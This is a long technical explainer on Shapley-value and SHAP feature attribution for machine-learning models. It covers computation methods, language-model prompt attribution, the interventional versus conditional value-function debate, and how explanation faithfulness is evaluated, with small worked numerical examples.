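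The SHAP paper gives the model's intercept as the constant to which these attributions are added, but the total equals the prediction only if the constant is the average prediction. Suppose a credit score is 20, plus 0.5 for every thousand of income, minus 10 for every missed payment. An applicant with an income of 60,000 and three missed payments scores 20. If applicants have an average income of 50,000 and one missed payment, the average score is 35. The attributions are then +5 for income and −20 for missed payments. Adding them to the average score gives the correct result, 35 + 5 − 20 = 20, while adding them to the intercept gives 20 + 5 − 20 = 5.

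### The cost of exact values

Shapley's formula needs the value of every group of features, and M features form 2^M groups. Thirty features give more than a billion values, which would take about 12 days to compute at a thousandth of a second each. A single value can require many queries to the model, because the software averages over the background data. With 100 background rows, even a sample of 2,000 groups requires 200,000 queries.

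Calculating Shapley values exactly is NP-hard for arbitrary models, so a general shortcut is unlikely. Available methods either estimate the values from a sample or exploit the structure of one kind of model. Chen and colleagues reviewed 24 algorithms and distinguished systematic error, which stays the same on every run, from random error, which varies between runs.

| Method | Models | Systematic error | Random error |
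|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of orders | any | no | yes |
| Kernel SHAP | any | little or none | yes |
| Linear SHAP, independent features | linear | no | no |
| Tree SHAP, independent features | trees | no | no |
| Tree SHAP, default | trees | yes | no |
| Deep SHAP | neural networks | yes | no |

The simplest method is to sample orders. It draws a random order, adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over many orders. The average converges on the right answer, but slowly, because halving the random error takes about four times as many queries.

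Tree SHAP, introduced by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, makes SHAP practical for random forests and boosted trees. The output of such a model is a sum over leaves, and Shapley values add when models are added, so the algorithm can treat each leaf separately. A leaf at depth five depends on at most five features, however many columns the table has. Its contribution is also a product with one factor per feature, so a short calculation can replace the sum over groups of features. The running time therefore grows polynomially with the size of the model rather than exponentially with the number of features. For 10,745 visits by kidney patients, with 333 features each, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that model-agnostic sampling would take almost two days of processor time.

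Tree SHAP is called exact because it computes the sum over groups of features exactly. By default, it estimates the model's output without a feature by following both branches wherever the tree tests that feature. This only approximates the average in SHAP's definition, so Chen and colleagues class the default version as biased. The alternative version treats the absent features as independent of the known ones, which changes the value function.

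Tree SHAP can also compute interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from the effects it shares with others. For "not bad", they would be −0.10 for "not", −0.40 for "bad", and +0.90 for the pair, which the method divides equally between the two words. Adding half of 0.90 to each word's own effect gives back the attributions of +0.35 for "not" and +0.05 for "bad". The interaction values show that both words have negative effects of their own, which the two attributions conceal, but they require a number for every pair of features. For the kidney data, computing these values by sampling would have taken more than three years of processor time.

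Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values for neural networks quickly and returns the same answer every time. A neural network is a chain of simple components, such as weighted sums and maximums, whose Shapley values are easy to compute. Deep SHAP computes them for each component and multiplies them backwards through the network, much as the chain rule combines derivatives. It treats each component as a straight line between its average and its actual input, so its error depends on how far the network departs from this linear behavior, and running it again won't reveal the error.

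### From single attributions to global charts

The most familiar SHAP plot is a bar chart of feature importance for a whole model. The software computes attributions for every prediction in a dataset, then averages their absolute values for each feature. It uses absolute values because positive and negative attributions can cancel. In a linear model, each feature's signed attributions average exactly zero over the background data, because the feature's deviations from its mean sum to zero.

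Each bar shows an average, so a frequent small effect and a rare large one can look the same. A test result that adds 2.0 to the risk score of one patient in a hundred, and nothing to anyone else's, gets a bar of 0.02, as does a feature that moves every patient's score by 0.02. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues therefore recommend a beeswarm plot, which draws one dot per person and places it according to the attribution. When they plotted a model of death risk trained on 79 features of 14,407 Americans, many medical tests had a long tail of dots on the right, showing that even tests with short bars had greatly raised the predicted risk of a few people. There were no matching tails on the left. They interpret this to mean that there are many ways for abnormal results to indicate an unusually early death, but few measurements that predict an unusually long life.

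Plotting a feature's attributions against its values shows differences that a bar chart averages away. Many people in the data had a systolic blood pressure of 180, but the attribution for that reading was higher for those who had developed high blood pressure young. A bar chart also hides effects that cancel within a single prediction. In a chart built from reviews like "not bad", the word "bad" would contribute 0.05, even though its effects were −0.4 and +0.5. And a long bar shows only that a feature changes predictions, not whether it improves them. To measure that, Tree SHAP can divide the model's error among the features instead of its output.

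### Getting more from each query

Much recent work tries to reduce the random error of sampling methods without adding queries. One common method is paired sampling, which queries both each sampled group of features and its complement, the group of all the others. Paired sampling had long worked well without a general explanation. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that Shapley values depend only on the differences in value between groups and their complements, and that paired sampling isolates these differences.

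"Not bad" has two such pairs. Half the difference between the scores for the full phrase and the empty review is 0.2, and half the difference between the scores for "not" and "bad" is 0.15. The attributions are therefore 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 for "not" and 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 for "bad". The calculation doesn't use the sums of the pairs, so an estimator can ignore them without losing accuracy. But a reader can't tell from the attributions whether the words interact. A classifier that returned 0.275 for an empty review, 0.625 for "not", 0.325 for "bad" and 0.675 for both would get the same two attributions, even though the words don't interact in that classifier.

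Fumagalli and colleagues built an estimator called OddSHAP on this result. It fits boosted trees to the queried outputs to find combinations of features that seem to matter, then runs a regression on those with an odd number of features. An earlier method, *PolySHAP* (2026), also adds combinations to Kernel SHAP's regression and is more accurate than Kernel SHAP, but the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable, since 101 features have 166,650 combinations of three. On a crime dataset with that many features, using about 11,000 queries, OddSHAP had a mean squared error of 0.13, compared with 0.75 for Leverage SHAP, a refinement of Kernel SHAP, and 2.7 for sampling of orders. Over eight datasets, OddSHAP had the best average rank of the eleven estimators compared.

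These methods decide how to sample before they see any output. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses earlier results to choose each new pair of queries, picking the pair that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the Shapley values. In tests on 15 explanation problems with 13 to 111 features, it had the lowest overall error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 queries, and it sometimes needed only about half as many queries as OddSHAP. Choosing the queries takes up to about a quarter of an hour for the largest problems. ShapleyOG still reaches a given accuracy sooner than OddSHAP when each query takes a tenth of a second or more, but OddSHAP is faster when each query takes a hundredth of a second.

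### Attributing a language model's output to its prompt

Large language models are typically slow to query, and their features typically interact strongly. The features are parts of the prompt, such as words, sentences or retrieved documents, and the software removes one by masking it. If the model answers true or false, its score for one of the answers can serve as the value function. For longer answers, researchers usually record how probable the original answer remains after masking. This measures how much each part of the prompt supports that answer, but it doesn't show what the model would have written with that part masked.

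*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of giving each word a single number with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods such as SHAP give "never" and "fails" positive attributions, although the two words are positive only together. SPEX also attributes the output to combinations of words. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one per combination, and each term changes sign when one of its words is removed. For "not bad", the average output is 0.475, and the terms are 0.175 for "not", 0.025 for "bad" and 0.225 for the pair. The two Shapley values leave out the pair's term, which is the largest.

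A 1,000-word prompt has far too many combinations of words to test, so SPEX relies on the observation that only a few of them usually matter. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy radio signals. Each important combination then leaves a recognisable pattern of sign changes in the outputs, which the algorithm decodes.

Kang and colleagues used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, so there was no reason to pull the lever. The model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the mistake mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the famous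 version of the puzzle. That is a more useful hint than "trolley" alone, though Kang and colleagues didn't confirm this explanation by changing the model or its training.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for a prompt with 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large combination of parts matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. Boosted trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs for randomly masked prompts and extracts the important combinations from the trees. Running time fell less, about threefold for a small sentiment classifier and fivefold for a model that matches images with captions.

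Both papers report that their methods reproduce a model's outputs under random masking around 20% better than methods that give one number per word. Butler and colleagues also cite results in which SHAP did worse at this than simply predicting the average output. That comparison puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because random masks of a long text nearly always hide about half the words, and the Shapley kernel gives those copies the least weight. The advantage over lasso is better evidence, because lasso also gives one number per word but learns from the same kind of masks as ProxySPEX.

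It is less clear that the combinations are the right ones. Kang and colleagues compared them with human annotations on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several passages. In one example with 128 sentences, the top combination of three was exactly the three sentences annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are a flat list, so they are a poor match for explanations of how parts combine. A method could find all the right sentences and still be wrong about how they interact. The explanations are also long. ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to match its full accuracy on film reviews and image captions, far fewer than the possible combinations but many more than most people would read.

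## What it means for a feature to be absent

A credit model with 30 inputs needs 30 numbers, so to treat income as absent, the software has to substitute something for it. The replacement is part of the value function, so two correct calculations that use different replacements can give different answers about whether a feature mattered at all.

### Three value functions

In the formulas below, x is the input to explain, S is the set of known features, S̄ is the set of absent ones, and X is a row drawn at random from the data. The simplest option is to take the absent features from a fixed reference r, such as an all-black image or an applicant with average values in every column:

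$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})$$

The interventional average uses many references instead of one:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

To compute the model's average output when some features are absent, the software takes a row of background data, overwrites the known features with the applicant's values, and runs the model. It repeats this for many rows and averages the outputs. In each run, the values for the absent features all come from the same row, so they are consistent with each other, but they may not be consistent with the applicant's known values.

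The conditional average preserves that fit as well:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The conditional average covers only cases that share the applicant's known values. Once several features are known, few or no rows will match them all exactly, so the software needs an extra model of how the features vary together. Sarpong and Commey point out that the interventional and conditional averages are equal only when the features are independent.

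Lundberg and Lee go through all three value functions in a few lines of the SHAP paper:

$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr] \;\approx\; \mathrm{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \;\approx\; f\bigl(x_S,\, \mathrm{E}[X_{\bar S}]\bigr)$$

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" defines SHAP values by the conditional average. Because this is hard to compute, the paper then assumes that the features are independent, which makes the conditional average equal to the interventional one. If the model is also linear, averaging its outputs gives the same result as running it once with the absent features set to their averages, which serve as a fixed reference. In practice, Kernel SHAP assumes independence but not linearity. It therefore computes the interventional average in place of the conditional one in the definition, and researchers disagree about whether this substitution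 is an error or an improvement.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose two yes/no features each equal 1 in 50% of cases and agree in 90% of cases. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. Both features equal 1 in the input being explained.

| | Fixed reference, both 0 | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
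| Value with neither feature known | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with only the first known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value with only the second known | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value with both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of the first** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Attribution of the second** | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The two averages differ only when the second feature alone is known. The interventional average takes the first feature's value from randomly chosen rows, where it is 1 half the time. The conditional average uses only rows in which the second feature is 1, and the first feature is also 1 in 90% of those. With the conditional average, averaging over the two possible orders gives the first feature (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 and gives the second feature, which the model never uses, (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2, or two fifths of the credit.

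*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the version in which the features always agree and each gets 0.25. This doesn't contradict the guarantee that Shapley values give nothing to a player who contributes nothing, because that guarantee concerns the value function, not the model. In the table, learning the second feature raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so the feature does contribute to the value function.

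Linear models have the same problem. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional attribution for a model with coefficients β₁ and β₂ and two features that have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1\Bigl(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_2\Bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\beta_2 x_1$$

If the model ignores the first feature, β₁ is zero, but the attribution is still ρβ₂x₁/2. The interventional attribution is β₁x₁, whatever the correlation.

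In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health data on 25,535 Americans to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. They deliberately left out body mass index. Conditional values still gave it credit, because it is correlated with features the model uses, and gave the other features less. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help detect a model's reliance on a proxy for a protected trait.

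The default version of Tree SHAP is meant to estimate the conditional average, but Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that trees contain no information about features they never test. For a tree that uses only the first feature in the example above, the default version would therefore return 0.5 and 0, the same as the interventional version.

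### Querying the model on impossible inputs

Interventional averaging never credits an unused feature, but it runs the model on combinations that may not exist. In Rozenfeld's example, a model's inputs include a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. To explain a prediction for a licensed adult, the software at some point keeps the licence and takes the age from other rows. If some of those rows belong to children, the model scores inputs such as a twelve-year-old with a licence. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two, so nearly every query uses an impossible combination. If the first two values are 2 and 3, the third has to be 6, but a value taken from another row will almost always be different. The model has not learned from such inputs, and tests on real data don't show how it handles them.

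LIME's default for tables goes further, since it draws a value for every column separately, so even the replaced values may not fit together.

In the worked example, the two features always agree, so three different models return the same output for every case in the data: one outputs the first feature, another outputs the second, and the last outputs 1 only if both are 1. Conditional attributions are 0.25 and 0.25 for all three. Interventional attributions are 0.5 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 and 0.25 for the last. The interventional attributions differ only because of queries in which the features disagree, which never happens in reality. The models do behave differently on those queries, and this would matter if the data changed, but nobody can observe it in the models' ordinary use.

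In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics measured how far such queries can distort an explanation. They took two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a function that returns the first. They then added five times the second feature to the function's output, but only outside a region that holds about 99.9% of the data. Both versions had zero test error, but interventional Shapley values for the altered version ranked the second feature above the first on more than half of 500 inputs. A developer could use the same trick to hide a model's bias.

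### The arguments for each average

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional average is the right definition and not just a convenient approximation. They separate a person's actual characteristics from the numbers someone enters into the model. A clerk can type a different income into the form without changing anything else about the applicant. To find out what that number does to the output, one should set it and leave the other fields at their usual distribution. In the notation of causal inference, where do(·) means setting a variable by hand, this gives

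$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathrm{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional average. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world, because the only causal claim is that a program's inputs determine its output.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, want v(S) to be a good estimate of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional average is the best such estimate because it has the smallest expected squared error. Knowing that a person holds a driving licence, for example, changes the best estimate of their age, and a value function that ignores this wastes information. They therefore tried to improve Kernel SHAP by estimating how the absent features depend on the known ones. One of their methods fits a normal distribution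 to the data, and another gives more weight to training rows that resemble the input in its known features. In a simulation with ten skewed, correlated features, a combination of these two had an average error of 0.20, compared with 1.18 for both the original Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP.

They also explained a boosted-tree model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. For one customer, according to their method, a group of related features raised the predicted risk more than any other group, but according to Kernel SHAP, the same group lowered it the most. Nobody knows the true values for this model, so the example shows only that the choice of method can reverse an explanation.

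The simulations don't settle the dispute, because each defined the correct attribution in a way that favored one method. Aas and colleagues measured error against conditional values, which Kernel SHAP could match only if the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average as the correct attribution. That is the interventional value by definition, so the interventional method was bound to do well.

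Chen and colleagues think the choice should depend on the purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to know how a particular model uses its inputs, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit someone using the model to learn about the world. The paper supports each recommendation with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub website to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then changed as many as ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they used the interventional ranking. But for a linear model, an interventional value is exactly the change in log odds from moving a feature to its average, so this result was almost guaranteed. We also learn little from the experiment about what applicants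 can do, since few can move their income to the average at will.

The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group, even when a different gene in the group affects the response. Conditional values spread credit over the group and identified more of the 40 genes than interventional values did.

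This is a better argument for conditional values, because the correct answer didn't depend on either definition. However, when Chen and colleagues replaced lasso with elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, interventional values recovered about as many true genes. Preparing the conditional values had taken six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. A scientist who wants correlated features to share credit may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation. Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values for most uses of explanation, where the aim is to understand the model.

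Kumar and colleagues are less optimistic and call the choice a catch-22. Interventional values depend on how the model behaves on inputs it was never meant to handle. Conditional values need a separate distribution for every set of known features, so the explanation comes partly from a second model that may have errors. They also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Adding an exact copy of the unused second column to the worked example lowers the first feature's conditional attribution from 0.30 to 0.23 and gives the two identical columns 0.13 each. Together, the two columns the model ignores now get more credit than the feature that determines its output, although the model hasn't changed. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different figures just because one included a redundant column.

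### Attempts at a middle way

One compromise is to keep the interventional average but discard unrealistic queries. ManifoldShap, the method that Taufiq and colleagues propose, uses the value function

$$v(S) = \mathrm{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\bigr]$$

where Z is the region of realistic inputs. In practice, a classifier judges how realistic each query is, and the software weights the model's outputs accordingly. In the experiment with two correlated features, ManifoldShap ranked the second feature first for about 10% of inputs after the alteration, compared with more than half for interventional values. The protection has a price, though. In the unaltered version, which doesn't use the second feature, ManifoldShap still ranked it first for 4% of inputs. Interventional values never did, and conditional values did so for more than 30%.

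The result depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of Z. In the worked example, the features disagree in 10% of cases. If Z includes those cases, ManifoldShap returns the interventional attributions of 0.5 and 0. If Z excludes them, knowing either feature determines the other, and the attributions become 0.25 and 0.25. The unused feature then gets even more credit than it does under the conditional average.

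Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, avoid the choice by splitting each conditional attribution into the direct effect of entering the feature's value into the model and the effect of what that value reveals about the features still unknown. In the worked example, the first feature's 0.3 is entirely a direct effect, and the second feature's 0.2 comes only from its correlation with the first.

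Michiels and colleagues imagine this model in two settings. In a court, the first feature is a previous offence and the second is race, and a convict needs to see that race has no direct effect. In a hospital, the features are a high heart rate and obesity, and the patient may benefit from knowing that obesity matters through heart rate. The split shows both facts, so it is more informative than either kind of attribution alone. But it still requires an estimate of how the features vary together, and its direct part differs from the interventional value, which is 0.5 for the first feature.

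The hospital example also needs an assumption about causes. If obesity raises heart rate, losing weight could lower the predicted risk, but if a third factor causes both, losing weight may not change it. A conditional attribution is the same in either case. Some methods therefore require a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a method that sets the known features by hand, as Janzing and colleagues do, but lets the other features respond as they would in the real world. In the worked example, the second feature would get 0.2 if it caused the first and nothing if the two only shared a cause.

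Asymmetric Shapley values, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, also use a causal graph, but they average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The attributions are 0.5 and 0 if the first feature causes the second, and 0.1 and 0.4 if the second causes the first. Averaging the two cases gives 0.3 and 0.2, which is the conditional result. Rozenfeld proves this equality for two features and concludes that conditional values are fundamentally flawed because they treat every correlation as a cause running in both directions. He considers the problems with interventional values practical, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly.

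Rozenfeld's argument is convincing if people read attributions as causes, and many do. It is weaker against Aas and colleagues, who only want to measure how much each feature improves an estimate of the output, because correlations do improve estimates. Causal graphs would resolve much of the dispute, but analysts seldom know the right graph for data with dozens of columns. Kumar and colleagues also consider it a weakness that the attributions depend so much on the analyst's assumptions.

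A simpler remedy is to report correlated features together. In the worked example, the pair gets 0.5 under either average, and only the split between the two features is in doubt. Aas and colleagues recommend summing the attributions within each group, although in their mortgage example the two methods still gave different totals for whole groups. Summing attributions afterward doesn't remove the effect of correlations between groups.

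### Background data and the question an explanation answers

Even with independent features, SHAP attributions depend on the background data. They explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction over those data, so changing the background changes the baseline for comparison.

The credit score in the earlier example is 20, plus 0.5 for every thousand of income, minus 10 for every missed payment. The applicant has an income of 60,000 and three missed payments. Suppose the lender approves two thirds of its applicants.

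| Background data | Average income | Average missed payments | Average score | Attribution of income | Attribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50,000 | 1 | 35 | +5 | −20 |
| Approved applicants | 65,000 | 0 | 52.5 | −2.5 | −30 |
| Refused applicants | 20,000 | 3 | 0 | +20 | 0 |

Each row adds up to the same score. Income helps this applicant in a comparison with everyone but hurts slightly in one with approved applicants. Missed payments are the main problem in the first two rows and have no effect in the third, because refused applicants have missed just as many on average. A person who wants to know why others were approved needs the second row. Most users will get something like the first, since software often draws its background from the training data.

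The average prediction can also be an odd baseline because, as Kumar and colleagues note, there may be no real case whose output equals it. The model in the worked example outputs only 0 or 1, but its attributions explain the output's distance from 0.5.

A single reference avoids that problem and makes the question more specific, but the answer depends heavily on which reference the analyst picks. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If both inputs are 0 in the reference, each gets an attribution of 0.5, because neither has an effect without the other. If the reference is 1 and 0, the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the reference.

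A feature that equals its reference value always gets an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it. If the software paints absent patches of a photograph black, a patch that was already black gets no credit, even if the model recognised a panda by its black ears.

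## Faithfulness: does the explanation match the model?

Two valid SHAP calculations can disagree because they use different background data, but an explanation can also be wrong about the model, for example by giving a large attribution to a feature that never affects the output. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and plausibility is how well it matches what people expect. For the pneumonia model that had learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, a negative attribution for asthma would have been faithful but implausible to doctors, while an explanation that left asthma out would have been more plausible but unfaithful.

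*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) shows why looking at an explanation isn't enough to establish whether it is faithful. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "bird" and the explanation highlights the background. Either the model relies on the background, or it relies on the bird and the explanation is wrong. If the explanation highlights the bird, either the model does rely on the bird, or it relies on something else and the explanation is wrong. This last case is the most dangerous, because it gives people a reason to trust a model they should reject.

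*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports that faithfulness scores also poorly predicted how clear reviewers found an explanation. In the study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with eight versions of Shapley values.

Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction shows what caused the error, which someone debugging the model needs to know.

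Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no known right answer to compare an explanation with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what influenced the model's output, we would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test something related that they can observe, and each substitute can mislead in a different way.

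### How well the surrogate fits

LIME's built-in check is the error that remains after it fits the surrogate. A large error is a clear warning, but a small one is harder to interpret because the error depends on how much weight each perturbed copy of the input gets.

For the review "not bad", LIME's surrogate has a total weighted squared error of 0.05 when copies that keep two, one and no words get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. SHAP's attributions, added to the score for an empty review, have an error of 0.20 on the same measure. LIME fits its coefficients to minimise this error, which makes it look four times as faithful as SHAP. On the full phrase alone, SHAP matches the model exactly and LIME is off by 0.06.

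The same thing happens with real data. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* compares the two methods on a random forest that uses ten features, mostly personality traits, to predict whether someone often consumes caffeine. On nearby copies of one person's data, the surrogate's agreement with the forest was 0.762 for LIME and 0.375 for SHAP, where 1 is perfect. LIME's sampling scheme generated the copies, which gave LIME an advantage. On the person's actual data alone, SHAP scored 0.949 and LIME 0.78, but this measure favours SHAP because its attributions add up to the prediction by design. SHAP fell short of 1 only because the explanation kept four of the ten features.

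Another test in the same paper uses the explanation to calculate the smallest change that should bring the person to the boundary between the two classes, then checks the black box's output at that point. SHAP came closer to the real boundary than LIME, despite its poor local fit. For neural networks and one kind of support vector machine trained on the same data, both methods fitted badly.

### Models with a known answer

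Another test is to explain a model that people can already read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted them to at most ten words for any review. They had each explanation method pick ten words and measured recall, the share of the model's words that the explanation included. LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both datasets. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

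This is good evidence that LIME can find the words a simple model uses, but the test was easy in several ways. A logistic regression adds up word effects before converting the total to a probability, so LIME's weighted sum has nearly the right form. Deleting a word is also a natural change for models that only record which words a review contains. LIME learned from 15,000 altered copies, three times the package's default for text, and its explanations could include as many words as the model could use.

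Recall also ignores irrelevant words in the explanation and the signs and sizes of the attributions. If a model uses six words and LIME lists those six plus four irrelevant ones, recall is 100%, even though 40% of the list is wrong. The test also provides little evidence about black boxes that combine hundreds of words, which are a much harder case.

Other benchmarks use artificial data with a built-in correct explanation. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five methods this way and found that correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. Quality also fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME. These results depend on how the benchmark divides credit between correlated features, which interventional and conditional values do differently.

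Many researchers instead ask people to mark the important words or image regions and treat their answers as correct. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this tends to measure plausibility. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation will highlight the water, but it will get a low score because annotators marked the boat. If the objects are usually in the middle of the picture, a method that always highlights the middle can score well without using the model.

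### Credit for unconnected pixels

Researchers can sometimes prove that a model doesn't use an input, even if they can't say exactly how it uses the others. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. Each neuron either fires or stays silent, and each connection has a weight of 0 or 1 (−1, 0 or 1 in some versions). A pixel can't affect the output if all its connections to the hidden layer, the neurons between input and output, have a weight of 0.

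Kar and colleagues treated a pixel as relevant if its SHAP value exceeded a threshold in either direction. They then counted how many of these pixels had no connection to the hidden layer.

| Samples used by SHAP | Mean computation time | Unconnected pixels among those marked relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds | 57.45% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 seconds | 46.34% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 seconds | 36.95% |

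The average is 47%. Kar and colleagues blame this on SHAP not using the network's internals, but that can't be the whole explanation, because interventional Shapley values can be computed or estimated by querying the model alone. They never credit an unused feature, so the exact value for an unconnected pixel is zero. An estimate from sampled orders would also be exactly zero, provided the other pixels kept the same values while the unconnected one changed.

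One possible cause is the value function. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are strongly correlated, so conditional values would give an unconnected pixel some credit, and more samples wouldn't remove that credit.

The other possible cause is estimation error, because Kernel SHAP's regression on a small sample can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose the review is "not bad film" and the classifier doesn't use "film". Besides the full and empty reviews, Kernel SHAP queries only "not" alone and "bad" alone, which score 0.1 and 0.4 below the empty review. The regression gives these words −0.1 and −0.4. But the three attributions have to add up to +0.4, the full review's score minus the empty review's, so "film" gets the remaining +0.9, the largest attribution. If the sample included every combination of the words, "film" would get zero.

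Estimation error is the more likely cause, because the share of unconnected pixels fell by about a third as the sample grew a hundredfold. SHAP's general-purpose algorithm also fills in absent features independently of the known ones, so it shouldn't credit a pixel for its neighbours. Still, 37% is a large share to remain after a million samples, and Kar and colleagues don't state the threshold or which of SHAP's algorithms they used. With a low threshold, even tiny errors count as relevance.

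The 47% is therefore a poor guide to SHAP's error rate elsewhere. It also depends on how many pixels lack a connection. If half the pixels lack one, marking pixels at random would give about 50%. The problem should largely disappear for tables with few features. According to *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, the SHAP package by default queries up to 2,048 groups of features, plus two more for each feature, which covers every possible group for up to 11 features. For 784 pixels, the default is 3,616 groups, a negligible fraction of the possible groups.

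Kar and colleagues offer an alternative whose explanations can never include an unconnected pixel. A logic solver searches the network's connections for a set of pixels that guarantees the output but would no longer do so if any pixel were dropped. For the networks that distinguished three digits, the search took three to eight minutes on average with the faster solver, and the sets contained 98 to 214 pixels. The method requires access to the network's weights, so it doesn't work on a true black box.

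### Deleting the top-ranked features

The most common way to test an explanation of a real black box is to remove the features it ranks highest. A deletion test replaces these features one at a time, starting from the top, and records the model's output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation's score. An insertion test starts from an erased input and puts the top features back. *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a 2022 survey, notes that some of these tests only check that high-ranked features matter, while others check that low-ranked ones don't.

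All of these tests must replace a removed feature with something, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) stresses that this choice strongly affects the result. For example, the credit score from earlier is 20, plus 0.5 for every thousand of income, minus 10 for every missed payment, so an applicant with an income of 60,000 and no missed payments scores 50. If an explainer replaces absent features with the averages of 50,000 and one missed payment, it attributes +5 to income and +10 to the clean payment record. Using zeros instead gives +30 for income and 0 for the payment record, since the applicant already has zero missed payments.

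| Values the test fills in | Scores when payments go first (average-filling explainer) | Scores when income goes first (zero-filling explainer) |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | 50, 40, 35 | 50, 45, 35 |
| Zeros | 50, 50, 20 | 50, 20, 20 |

Each explainer scores higher than the other on the test that uses its own fill-in values. Both describe the model correctly, so the test only shows which one makes the same assumption as the tester.

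Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this for linear models. If the test replaces features with zeros, the best possible rankings come from methods that multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, or do something equivalent. If the test adds random noise, the best rankings come from methods that use the coefficients alone. They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with a standard image network, and found that the deletion rankings changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted features.

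Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from the early steps, when the images were still mostly filler and looked nothing like the training data. Most types of filler weren't neutral either, since the network confidently assigned a class to an image that contained nothing else. Picard and colleagues found no existing filler that both removed the information and kept the images realistic. Their alternative does better on this trade-off, but constructing it requires access to the network's internal layers.

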